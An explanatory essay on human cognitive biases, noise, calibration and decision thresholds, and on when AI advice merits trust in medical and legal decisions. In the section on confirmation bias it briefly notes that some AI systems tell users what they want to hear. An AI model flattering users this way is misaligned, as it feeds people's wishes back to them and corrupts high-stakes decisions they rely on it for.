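# Human cognitive biases and when to trust AI judgement in high-stakes decisions

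## What does it mean to say that an AI judges better than a person?

A cognitive bias is a tendency to depart from a stated standard of correct judgement in a predictable direction. Psychologists have catalogued such biases since the 1970s. People forget, reason towards what they want to believe, and choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. Statistical formulas, and more recently AI systems that learn from large bodies of data and text, have moved into work that doctors, judges and officials used to do unaided. Many people now argue that, because human judgement is biased, AI advice deserves more trust, especially where errors are grave. Whether that follows depends on what "judging better" means, since an AI can judge better than a person by one reasonable definition and worse by another.

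### Bias, and the standard behind it

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) became the model for this research. It describes three heuristics, or mental shortcuts. People judge whether a thing belongs to a class by how much it resembles the class (representativeness), they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (availability), and they estimate a number by adjusting from one they already have (anchoring). Tversky and Kahneman thought these shortcuts saved effort and usually worked, but led to systematic and predictable errors.

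*Judgment under Uncertainty* opens with an example about distance. People take a sharp outline as a sign that an object is near, so they often overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in clear air. Anyone who knows the weather can predict the direction of the error, and this predictability separates a bias from an ordinary mistake.

We can call a judgement biased only if we know or assume the right answer. We can check an estimate of distance with a tape measure. Sometimes logic is enough to reveal an error. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) describes an experiment in which one group put a value on airport safety equipment that would save 150 lives, while other groups valued equipment that would save some percentage of the 150. The groups given a figure above 90 per cent valued the equipment more highly than the group told it would save everyone,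 even though 98 per cent of 150 is only 147. In other cases, the standard is probability theory, which determines how much a test result should change a doctor's estimate of the chance that a patient is ill. Sometimes the standard is the later outcome, such as whether the patient had a heart attack.

Some judgements can't be checked against a later outcome. For example, no later event shows that a four-year prison sentence was a year too long. A critic can show that judges treat similar cases differently, but deciding which judge was right requires a legal or moral view.

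The word "bias" also has several meanings. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, an interview with Nesterak, Kahneman distinguished bias as an average error from bias as a psychological mechanism that produces errors. In law and public debate, the word often means discrimination against a group. An AI system might not anchor as people do and still overestimate on average, or treat two groups unequally, so "AI is less biased" can be true in one sense and false in another.

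### Noise, accuracy and calibration

Noise is unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same. If two doctors in one emergency department would give the same patient different diagnoses, the department is noisy, even if nobody learns which doctor was right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Noise* with Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, lists several sources in The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023). One judge may be stricter than another overall. One may be hard on benefit claims for depression and easy on claims for chronic pain, while a colleague does the opposite. The same judge may also be stricter when tired.

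Noise is a property of a set of judgements, so it can't be seen in a single decision, whereas bias sometimes can, for example when an employer turns down the best candidate because she is a woman. An organisation can measure noise without knowing any right answers by giving the same case to several people who do the same job and comparing their judgements. Kahneman recalled an insurance company whose executives expected underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent and found that they differed by something like 55 per cent.

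Both kinds of error add up in a simple way. Take a judge who makes many numerical estimates and later learns the true values. The bias is the average error, and the noise is the spread of the errors around that average, which statisticians express as a standard deviation (SD). Each error is therefore the bias plus some deviation. Square the errors, average them, and the cross term vanishes, because the deviations average to zero. What remains is

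mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise² is the variance, the square of the SD. Kahneman called this equation "completely trivial" and extremely important all the same, and he suspected that in many situations noise does more damage than bias.

Suppose judge A estimates how many minutes operations will last, with a bias of 10 minutes and a noise SD of 5. A's mean squared error is 10² + 5² = 125. Judge B has a bias of 4 and a noise SD of 12, so B's mean squared error is 4² + 12² = 160. B is less accurate than A despite being much less biased.

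The order flips again if a hospital can use several judges. Averaging the estimates of four judges like B, whose deviations are independent of one another, cuts the variance to a quarter, 36, so the mean squared error is 52. Four judges like A only get down to about 106, because averaging doesn't reduce a bias they share. Similarly, an AI system that thousands of hospitals use may be very consistent, but any bias it has will affect all of them, and asking it again won't remove that bias.

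Many judgements are given as probabilities, and these should also be calibrated, meaning that the judge's stated confidence matches the share of cases in which the judge is right. When a calibrated doctor gives patients a 20 per cent chance of pneumonia, about one in five of them has it. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, however. If one patient in ten has a disease, a judge who gives everybody a 10 per cent chance of having it is perfectly calibrated but does not help distinguish the patients who have it from those who don't.

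Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that naive Bayesian classifiers, a simple family of programs for sorting cases into classes, tend to rank cases in the right order but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. A hospital could use such a program to decide whom to see first, but should not use its raw probabilities to decide whom to operate on.

### From a probability to a decision

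Even perfectly accurate probabilities are not enough to decide what to do. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) treat recent AI as an improvement in prediction and use "judgment" for the separate task of working out what each outcome would be worth. "Valuation" is a clearer name for that task, since "judgement" ordinarily covers both prediction and valuation.

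A small model, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced into medicine, shows where the valuation enters. A doctor thinks a patient has a disease with probability p and must either treat or not, with no further test available. Treating a healthy patient is a false alarm; failing to treat a sick one is a miss. The expected cost of treating is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, and the expected cost of not treating is p times the cost of a miss. Treatment becomes the better choice when p rises above the action threshold

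p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating the sick, which is lost when a case is missed, and H is the net harm of treating the healthy. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 10 per cent, so the doctor should treat a patient with a 15 per cent chance of disease even though that patient is probably healthy. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives an example from each end of the range. Doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

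A judge who makes fewer errors can still be the worse one if some errors do more harm than others. For example, two systems might screen 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a disease. System X misses 40 of them and raises 10 false alarms, so it is right in 95 per cent of cases. System Y misses 10 and raises 150 false alarms, so it is right in 84 per cent. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does nine, X's errors do 370 units of harm and Y's do 240.

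Medical statisticians measure this with net benefit, which is the share of patients who are true positives, minus the share who are false positives multiplied by p*/(1 − p*), here one ninth. X scores about 0.059 and Y about 0.073. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* sensibly adds that a classifier should also beat treating everyone and treating no one, both of which score zero in this example. A good score for the probabilities themselves cannot replace net benefit. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* argues this about the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, and uses net benefit as its measure of clinical usefulness.

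A treatment threshold only works if the system's probabilities are calibrated. Suppose that missing an illness is nine times as harmful as treating a healthy person, so a doctor should treat patients whose risk is above 10 per cent. If the system reports a 5 per cent risk for a group in which 15 in 100 are ill, a doctor who follows it will send the whole group home when they should be treated.

A doctor who overestimates the risk of disease and a doctor who estimates it correctly but dreads missing a case will both treat many healthy patients. Only the first is making an error of prediction. An observer who has only the treatment records can't tell the two apart, and may mistake a difference in values for bias.

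The right decision also depends on the patient's values. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much the patient minds the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease. The threshold for treatment rises in proportion to this weight, so doubling the weight raises a threshold of 10 per cent to 20 per cent, and two patients with identical scans can rightly get different treatment. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that some choices change the person who makes them, so people cannot learn from any estimate of the outcome what it will mean to live with it. This is probably true of only a fairly narrow class of decisions. Most patients can say beforehand which of two outcomes they fear more, and a good estimate is then very useful to them. Agrawal and colleagues find that better forecasts make it more worthwhile to think about the payoffs,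 as long as the payoffs are not too difficult to value.

### When the stakes are high

Kunreuther and colleagues define a high-stakes decision as one with a large possible loss, financial or emotional, and a high cost of reversing the choice. They add that feedback on such decisions is often "sparse and censored". Feedback is censored when the decision itself hides the outcome. For example, a judge who refuses bail never finds out whether the defendant would have come back for trial.

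People draw odd lessons from such feedback. In an earthquake simulation that Kunreuther and colleagues describe, participants whose protection did not work spent too much on it, because they saw the damage continue and concluded that they had not bought enough. Those with effective protection spent too little, because they saw little damage and concluded that earthquakes were not so dangerous. Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein generalise the point in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), arguing that the quality of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities.

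Missing feedback makes AI harder to evaluate as well. Court records show how released defendants behaved, but not how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so a researcher comparing an algorithm with bail judges has to make assumptions about the jailed group. As a result, the claim that an AI is more accurate is hardest to check in some of the settings where it would matter most.

### Adviser, second reader, decider

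AI can play different roles in a decision. As an adviser, it makes a recommendation and a person decides, which researchers call a judge-advisor system. As a second reader, it examines the same case separately, such as a scan that a radiologist has also read, and the case is reviewed again if they disagree. As a decider, it makes the decision itself, perhaps subject to appeal. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes a pilot programme in Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. Keith Magnuson, who is 83 and has a painful spinal condition, was refused an injection three times, and by his account he learned at the third refusal that an AI had made the decision.

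For a decider, its own error rate is most of what one needs to know about accuracy. A second reader is useful to the extent that it misses different cases from the person; two readers who overlook the same tumours are hardly better than one. With an adviser the result depends on what the person does with the advice, and there are four possibilities:

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
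| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance means accepting wrong AI advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct AI advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, which could lead to a preventable death. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, Raees and Papangelis (2026) insist on distinguishing reliance from trust. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so a person can rely on a system without trusting it much.

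How often people accept an AI's advice is, by itself, a poor measure of how well they use it. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a doctor accepts its advice in 90. The doctor may have accepted exactly the 90 correct recommendations. But if the doctor chose at random, we would expect about 81 of the accepted recommendations to be correct and 9 to be wrong, and about 9 correct ones to be rejected.

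The table also leaves out what the person thought beforehand. If a doctor and an AI independently make the same mistake, the table counts it as over-reliance, even though the advice changed nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts over-reliance only when the person starts with the right answer and gives it up for the AI's wrong one. This is a better measure of the advice's influence, but it requires people to commit to an answer first, which they often won't do in a busy hospital.

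Both versions classify cases in hindsight. If a source is right 99 times in 100, someone who accepts its advice in the one case where it is wrong has over-relied by definition, even though they may have done nothing unreasonable. By contrast, Raees and Papangelis hold that a user who follows a highly accurate system on everything may score well but is merely complying. For a patient, the accuracy of the decisions surely matters more than whether the user was merely complying, unless the user could have spotted the bad advice.

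### The argument

Sunstein (2022) argues in *Governing by Algorithm* that people make errors because their judgement is biased and noisy. He says that algorithms eliminate noise and can reduce or even remove cognitive biases, because they rely on statistical predictors instead of mental shortcuts. He grants that they can also encode discrimination. On decisions with lives at stake, Sunstein has said that if an algorithm reduces the human decision maker's noise and bias, the moral case for using it "starts to look really strong".

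The popular version of the argument tends to leave out the "if". In *I would rather be judged by a robot*, Downes (2026) summarises an article by Zoe McCallum, who prefers an AI judge on the grounds that it knows all of the law, its rulings do not vary with the time of day, and humans are far more biased. Without the details, her argument is that humans are biased and AI is less so, and therefore we should trust AI. Downes objects that people sense differences between cases that they cannot name, and that current AI misses them.

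This argument leaves out how large human biases are and whether they affect the professionals who make these decisions, not just volunteers in a laboratory. It also treats AI as a single thing. Sunstein's point that algorithms give the same answer every time is true of a fixed formula, but not necessarily of a chatbot. We also can't assume that AI is less biased. Yaniv Dover, who ran a study with more than 43,000 simulated decisions about people, says in GlobeNewswire's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026) that AI biases can be more systematic than human ones and sometimes stronger.

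Even if both premises hold, the argument also needs a premise about noise, because the comparison of judges A and B shows that lower bias does not guarantee higher accuracy. The AI must also be accurate on the kind of case at hand, which its average accuracy on other cases may not show. And somebody must decide how bad each possible error would be, because a probability alone does not determine what to do.

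When an AI acts as an adviser, the judgement of the person it advises also matters. In *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025) simulate pairs of human decision-makers and algorithmic advisers, and point out that little is known about how biased advice and noisy human judgement interact. In a court, trust may also require things that an error rate does not measure, such as reasons that a defendant can contest and an official who answers for the result.

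## How do memory, framing and anchoring distort a sincere judgement?

Much of the evidence that human judgement is biased goes back to a handful of experiments from the 1970s and early 1980s. People can make some of the errors in these experiments without any wish to be wrong. A witness who wants to tell the truth can misremember, and a patient with nothing to gain from either answer can choose differently when the doctor words the options differently. Other teams have since repeated many of these experiments, sometimes with thousands of participants, and found some effects to be larger than in the original, others smaller, and a few absent.

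### Memory as reconstruction

Most psychologists think that people rebuild an event each time they recall it, from traces of what they saw and from what they have learned since. The rebuilt version feels like the original, so people have no sign that it includes details they learned later.

In the best-known demonstration, *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. For some of the students, the question replaced "hit" with "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped into" or "contacted". The average estimate ranged from 31.8 miles per hour for "contacted" to 40.8 for "smashed into". The cars' actual speed made much less difference. Four of the films showed crashes staged at known speeds, and the students' average estimates were 37.7 miles per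 hour for a crash at 20, and 39.7 and 36.1 for two crashes at 40.

A student who can't decide between 30 and 40 mph might take a hint from the verb without remembering the crash any differently. To test whether the verb changed the memory itself, Loftus and Palmer showed a film of a crash to 150 more students and asked them a week later whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film. Of the 50 students whose question about speed had used "smashed into", 16 said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 whose question had used "hit" and 6 of the 50 who had not been asked about speed. Loftus and Palmer proposed that what a witness sees and what the witness hears afterwards merge into a single memory, and that the witness can't tell later which detail came from where.

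The effect of the verb has replicated poorly. In *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024) tested 1,204 people online and found no overall effect on speed estimates, even between "smashed into" and the much milder "contacted". They also list failed replications from 1978, 1988 and 2021. In their data, people who wrote short descriptions of the accident were more likely to give speed estimates that matched the verb than people who wrote long ones. That would make sense if less detailed memories are easier to distort, but the analysis was exploratory.

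The broken-glass result is also less clear-cut than textbooks suggest. Zwaan's *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope* describes preparations for a replication in about 20 languages and reports that Loftus now recalls the students may have heard glass breaking. If so, some of those who said they saw broken glass were combining a real sound with a suggestive verb.

The broader finding, that people change what they report about an event after receiving misleading information about it, is better supported. This is called the misinformation effect. In a 1978 experiment, Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of a red Datsun approaching a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign, and later mentioned the wrong sign in a question. In *The misinformation effect* (2026), Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, including Loftus, repeated one of the 1978 experiments with a crash video made in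 the computer game Grand Theft Auto. Participants who later saw statements from supposed fellow witnesses naming the wrong sign picked the right one less often than the control group.

They may have been going along with the other witnesses without believing them. To test this, Wiechert and colleagues offered four possible answers instead of two and had people bet points on their confidence. The effect shrank but did not disappear, so compliance explains only part of it. A jury would hear about the wrong sign in either case, but the difference matters more for the remedy, because a witness who still has access to the original memory may be able to use it after a warning. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, Smołka and Rubínová (2026) showed 309 people four videos of surveillance missions and then gave them false details. A later warning made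 people less likely to accept those details in a recognition test.

Suggestion can also produce memories of whole events. In 1995 Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell led about a quarter of their participants to remember, fully or partly, being lost in a shopping mall as children, although this had not happened. Researchers who ran similar studies disagreed about what counted as a false memory, so Scoboria and colleagues applied one coding system to transcripts from eight of the studies. *Replicating a classic false memory study*, in The Skeptic, reports that they classified 30.4 per cent of the cases as false memories.

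A common laboratory test of false memory, in which people "remember" words that were never on a list, would be almost no help to a court trying to identify witnesses who are easily swayed by misleading questions. Ost, Blank and colleagues (2013), in *False Memory ≠ False Memory*, gave 120 people both this test and a misinformation experiment. Both effects were robust, but the average correlation between them was −0.01.

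### Eyewitnesses and their confidence

Mistaken memories can put innocent people in prison. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 147 exonerations in the United States in 2024. Mistaken identification by a witness contributed to 38 of them (26 per cent), perjury or false accusation to 72 per cent, and official misconduct to 71 per cent. The categories overlap, but lies and misconduct were far more common in these cases than honest misidentifications. The pattern held in 2025, when the Registry recorded 97 exonerations. Tennessee Innocence Project's *When the system gets it wrong* reports perjury or false accusation in 73 per cent of that year's cases and misconduct in 72 per cent.

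We can't infer from these figures how often witnesses are wrong, because they cover only the errors that someone discovered and corrected, and leave out all the correct identifications. They also vary with the crimes in the sample. Of the 2024 exonerations, 23 were for drug offences, where the case seldom depends on a witness picking out a stranger. In Indiana, mistaken identification was involved in 36 per cent of known wrongful convictions, according to the Innocence Project's *The Breakthrough Policy Wins We Secured That Shaped 2025*.

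A single eyewitness identification can still be enough to convict someone. Eric Wright was 17 when two men robbed a convenience store in Memphis in 1989, and he spent nearly 36 years in prison for the crime. According to the Tennessee Innocence Project, the fingerprints did not match his and no physical evidence connected him to the robbery, but one witness of another race picked him out. People are generally worse at recognising faces of a race other than their own.

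Jurors tend to believe witnesses who sound certain, and for a long time many psychologists told courts that certainty was a poor guide to accuracy. In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, John Wixted and Gary Wells (2017) argued that this was too sweeping, because a witness's confidence at the first identification is informative if the police run the line-up properly. A proper line-up has only one suspect, who doesn't stand out, and is run by an officer who doesn't know who the suspect is. The officer warns the witness that the culprit may be absent and records the witness's confidence immediately after the identification. Under those conditions, they found, highly confident witnesses were very rarely wrong.

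A witness's confidence at trial is a weaker guide to accuracy than their initial confidence, because by then they know that the police have charged the suspect and may have seen his face several times. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett read the trial records of people whom witnesses had misidentified and DNA evidence later cleared. In 57 per cent of these trials, the witnesses testified that they had not been certain at first. Wixted and Wells interpret many of these early doubts as warnings that the courts ignored.

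Garrett himself disagrees with some of this. In *Convicting with Confidence?*, Berkowitz, Garrett, Fenn and Loftus (2020) accept that initial confidence can be useful, but they object to treating it as the most important sign of accuracy and argue that its role in the DNA cases has been exaggerated. Police often don't follow the ideal procedure, and a witness who had a poor view can still be confident.

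The chance that a confident identification is correct also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of suspects in line-ups who are guilty. Suppose that witnesses confidently pick out the suspect in 30 per cent of line-ups where the suspect is guilty and 1 per cent where the suspect is innocent. If half of all suspects are guilty, about 97 per cent of these identifications are correct (0.5 × 30 against 0.5 × 1). If the police put people in line-ups on thin evidence, so that only one suspect in five is guilty, the figure falls to about 88 per cent (0.2 × 30 against 0.8 × 1), even though the witnesses are just as good. "Highly confident" doesn't correspond to a fixed probability of being right, so a court that wants a calibrated figure has to know how the police choose their suspects.

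Both sides want the police to write down the witness's confidence at the first identification, before anyone can give feedback. If the police record only that the witness identified the defendant, and leave out two minutes of hesitation, neither a judge nor an AI assessing the case from the file can tell that the witness was unsure.

### Hindsight

People also misremember their own earlier opinions. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (Baruch Fischhoff, 1975) describes an experiment in which people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told some groups that the war had ended in a particular way, and gave each of these groups a different outcome, so most received false information. People rated the outcome they were given as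 more probable than people who were told no outcome did. They did so even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know how the war had ended. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with several hundred people and found the bias again.

Fischhoff argues that people quickly fit a known outcome into their understanding of the events that led to it. Details that point towards the outcome start to look important, other details fade, and people can no longer reconstruct how uncertain the outcome seemed before.

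Misremembering a prediction once the outcome is known spoils learning, because people learn from being surprised. Suppose a doctor puts a patient's chance of a heart attack at 5 per cent and sends the patient home, and the patient has one. If she remembers the 5 per cent, she can ask whether it was too low and check what happened to other patients to whom she gave the same figure. But if she now recalls having been quite worried, she sees no error to correct. A colleague who reviews the case knowing the outcome may make the opposite mistake and call the estimate careless, when it was the best anyone could have made.

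A prediction program usually records its forecasts, which makes them easier to audit than forecasts a person recalls from memory. A doctor can get much of the same advantage without AI by writing down her probabilities before she learns the outcome.

### Framing

A framing effect is a change of choice caused by wording the same options differently. The standard example is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and the participant must choose between two programmes. One group read about lives saved and another about deaths:

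| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose it | One-third chance that all 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is: 28% chose it |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die: 22% chose it | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 do: 78% chose it |

Saving 200 of 600 people is the same as letting 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. Each person saw only one wording, so the experiment could not show anyone switching. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the participants (72 minus 22 per cent) would have chosen differently under the other wording.

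Each programme saves 200 people on average, and a reasonable person could prefer either. We are judging the choices only by their consistency, so we can tell that something has gone wrong but not which group chose better. An AI would pass this test if it always picked the certain programme or always picked the gamble.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. On this theory, people value gains and losses from a reference point, and each further unit matters less than the one before. The first wording takes 600 deaths as the reference point, so every life saved is a gain. The second takes no deaths as the reference point, so every death is a loss. As an illustration, suppose that the value of saving a number of lives is its square root, and the value of losing them is minus the square root:

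- Lives saved: the certain programme is worth √200 ≈ 14.1, and the gamble ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2.
- Deaths: the certain programme is worth −√400 = −20, and the gamble −⅔ × √600 ≈ −16.3.

The certain programme scores higher in the first case and the gamble scores higher in the second. Full prospect theory also gives losses more weight than gains and distorts probabilities, but the example works without either feature.

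Some critics doubt that the two wordings mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" can be read as "at least 200", which leaves the fate of the other 400 open, and "400 people will die" can be read as "at least 400". Read that way, the certain programme is better under the first wording than under the second, so switching is sensible. David Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, reported that the effect disappeared when the problem said "exactly". Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016), in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*, still found it after removing the ambiguity. The ambiguous numbers probably explain some of the effect but not all of it.

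Another possibility is that people learn something from the speaker's choice of words. Holmes and colleagues describe a study in which people thought a basketball player was more valuable when told he "made 60 per cent" of his free throws than when told he "missed 40 per cent". A listener may reasonably infer that someone who mentions the successes thinks the player is better than average. The effect vanished among people who knew a lot about the sport and presumably needed the hint less.

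A patient who takes a hint from a surgeon's wording is not irrational either. But the surgeon may have chosen the words out of habit, and then the patient is relying partly on a hint the surgeon didn't intend. Giving both figures (of 100 patients, 90 survive the operation and 10 die) takes little effort and helps guard against this. The same precaution applies to an AI that words the options for a person.

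### Anchoring

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated anchoring with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. The number, or anchor, appeared random, so participants had no reason to treat it as a clue. They were asked whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, and then asked to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the 10 and 45% among those who saw the 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

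Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. This fits another of their experiments, in which school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median answer of 512, and those who saw the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. In five seconds people can do a few multiplications and then have to extrapolate, and the first few products are smaller when the sequence starts from 1. The right answer is 40,320, so both groups adjusted far too little.

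Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed instead that anchors work by selective recall. To decide whether a quantity could be as high as the anchor, people look for reasons why it might be, and those reasons are still in mind when they make their own estimate. In one of their experiments, people considered whether the average temperature in Germany was higher or lower than a given figure. They then recognised summer-related words faster if the figure was high, and winter-related words faster if it was low.

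Both accounts are probably right, for different cases. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich found evidence that people adjust from an anchor when they supply it themselves. For example, many Americans work out when George Washington became president by starting from 1776 and moving forwards. Selective recall seems to explain more when the number comes from someone else. Thinking harder helps people who stopped adjusting too soon, but it may only give them more reasons to favour a number someone else supplied. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that anchoring weakened when people had to list reasons why the anchor might be wrong.

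### The size of the effects

The most useful check on framing and anchoring comes from a project known as Many Labs. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, ran 13 psychological effects in 36 samples with 6,344 participants in all, and published the results in 2014. They report effects as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. When d is 0.6, about 73 per cent of one group lies above the other group's average. When it is 2.4, about 99 per cent does. (Both percentages assume that the answers follow a bell curve.)

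| Effect | Original d | Replication d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring, four questions | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 |
| Refusing to "allow" a speech against democracy more readily than "forbidding" it | 0.65 | 1.96 |
| The disease problem | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| Braving the cold for a football match because the ticket cost money | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Imagining contact with a member of another group makes people more willing to meet them | 0.86 | 0.13 |
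| Seeing the American flag makes people more conservative | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Seeing money makes people defend the social system | 0.80 | −0.02 |

Anchoring was very strong. The result is only loosely comparable with the original, which had a different design and reported an average over 15 questions. Klein and colleagues also presented the anchors as information about the quantity being estimated, such as the height of Mount Everest, so some of the shift in people's estimates may have been a sensible use of a hint.

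In replication, the framing effect in the disease problem was about half its original size. The wording originally shifted the share choosing the certain programme by 50 percentage points, while the replication's d of 0.60 corresponds to a shift of somewhat under 30. That is still large for a change of wording, and it varied little between samples. Flag priming and currency priming did not replicate, and imagined contact barely did, with a significant effect in the expected direction in only 4 of the 36 samples.

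Results varied little between American and foreign participants, or between laboratory and online settings. The size of an effect may still differ on other tasks. Monin and Oppenheimer, in *Commentaries and Rejoinder*, point out that a replication with a single set of materials is weak evidence about other materials, and they recommend testing several versions. The figure of 0.60 comes from one story about 600 people and a disease, so we can't use it to predict how far wording will move a patient who is deciding about an operation, or a doctor who has treated hundreds of similar cases.

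A larger successor, *Many Labs 2* (2018), tested 28 findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the findings, or 54 per cent, replicated by the usual test of statistical significance. Two that failed are closely related to the effects in this section. One was that people are more likely to pick an option with both striking strengths and striking weaknesses, whether they are asked which option to choose or which to reject. The other was that a number people happen to see, such as one in a product's name, pulls an unrelated estimate towards it. Anchoring is reliable when people have to consider the number as a possible answer, but there is much less evidence that it occurs when they only happen to see the number.

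## How does wanting a conclusion distort the weighing of evidence?

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. Anchoring and framing affect even people who don't care what the answer is, but in many high-stakes decisions people want a particular answer. A surgeon would rather believe that his operation was necessary, and a prosecutor would rather believe that the man she charged is guilty.

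### Building a justification

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that would persuade an impartial observer. Wanting the conclusion affects which memories they retrieve, which rules of reasoning they apply, and how hard they look for flaws. Each piece of the justification may be true, so the result feels objective. People don't notice that if they had wanted a different conclusion, they would have remembered other facts and perhaps justified the opposite.

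In one experiment that Kunda describes, she and two colleagues led some participants to believe that extraversion was an advantage and others that introversion was. Both extraverts and introverts saw themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was the advantage. But the extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did, so the wish to have the favored trait shifted their self-image only within the limits of what they knew about themselves.

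A wish can also affect how people use statistics. In one puzzle, a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green, and participants estimate the probability that the witness is right. They are told how reliable the witness is and how common green cars are, but usually ignore the latter, the base rate. When Ginossar and Trope asked participants to answer as the green car company's lawyer, the participants used the base rate and gave much lower estimates when it was low. Forensic experts who favour the side that hired them are in a similar position. Kunda notes, however, that the participants playing the lawyer may just have thought harder, since the experiment did not show whether they would have ignored a base rate that hurt their case.

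Wanting to be accurate reduces some biases. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who expected to have to justify their judgements anchored less and relied less on first impressions. In Philip Tetlock's studies, this worked only if people knew about the requirement before they saw the evidence. Telling them afterwards, but before they gave their judgement, made no difference.

### Confirmation bias without a wish

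Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, or to interpret evidence as supporting it. People can show this bias without wanting the belief to be true. A doctor who suspects cancer does not hope to find it, but may still look for signs of it and overlook signs of something else. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and so judged them to be weaker. This could be because people wanted to protect their beliefs, or because the conflicting arguments surprised them.

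Bias from wanting a conclusion and bias from already believing it need different remedies. A second surgeon with no stake in the case won't share the first one's wish to have been right, but may share his beliefs if both learned from the same textbooks. An AI system trained on those textbooks may share them too. It has no career to protect, but some AI systems give users the answers they want to hear, so the first surgeon's wish can still influence the advice he gets.

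### The capital punishment experiment

The best-known experiment on biased weighing is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 24 who firmly supported capital punishment and 24 who firmly opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding the opposite. One study compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates before and after states adopted it. The researchers varied which method produced which result, so a general preference for one method can't explain the students' judgements of the studies.

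The students saw each study's result first. Then they read the details, criticisms and the researchers' replies, and rated from −8 to 8 how well the study had been done.

| Average rating of the study | Supporters of capital punishment | Opponents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found that it deters murder | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Found that it does not | −1.6 | −0.3 |

Supporters and opponents of capital punishment each gave a better rating to the study that agreed with them, a pattern Lord and colleagues called biased assimilation. The researchers also concluded that mixed evidence had driven the two sides further apart. At the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against.

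Kunda points out that earlier in the experiment, when students had seen only a study's result, both groups said it had moved their views in its direction. They resisted the unwelcome study only after reading criticisms that gave them the means to refute it, which fits her theory.

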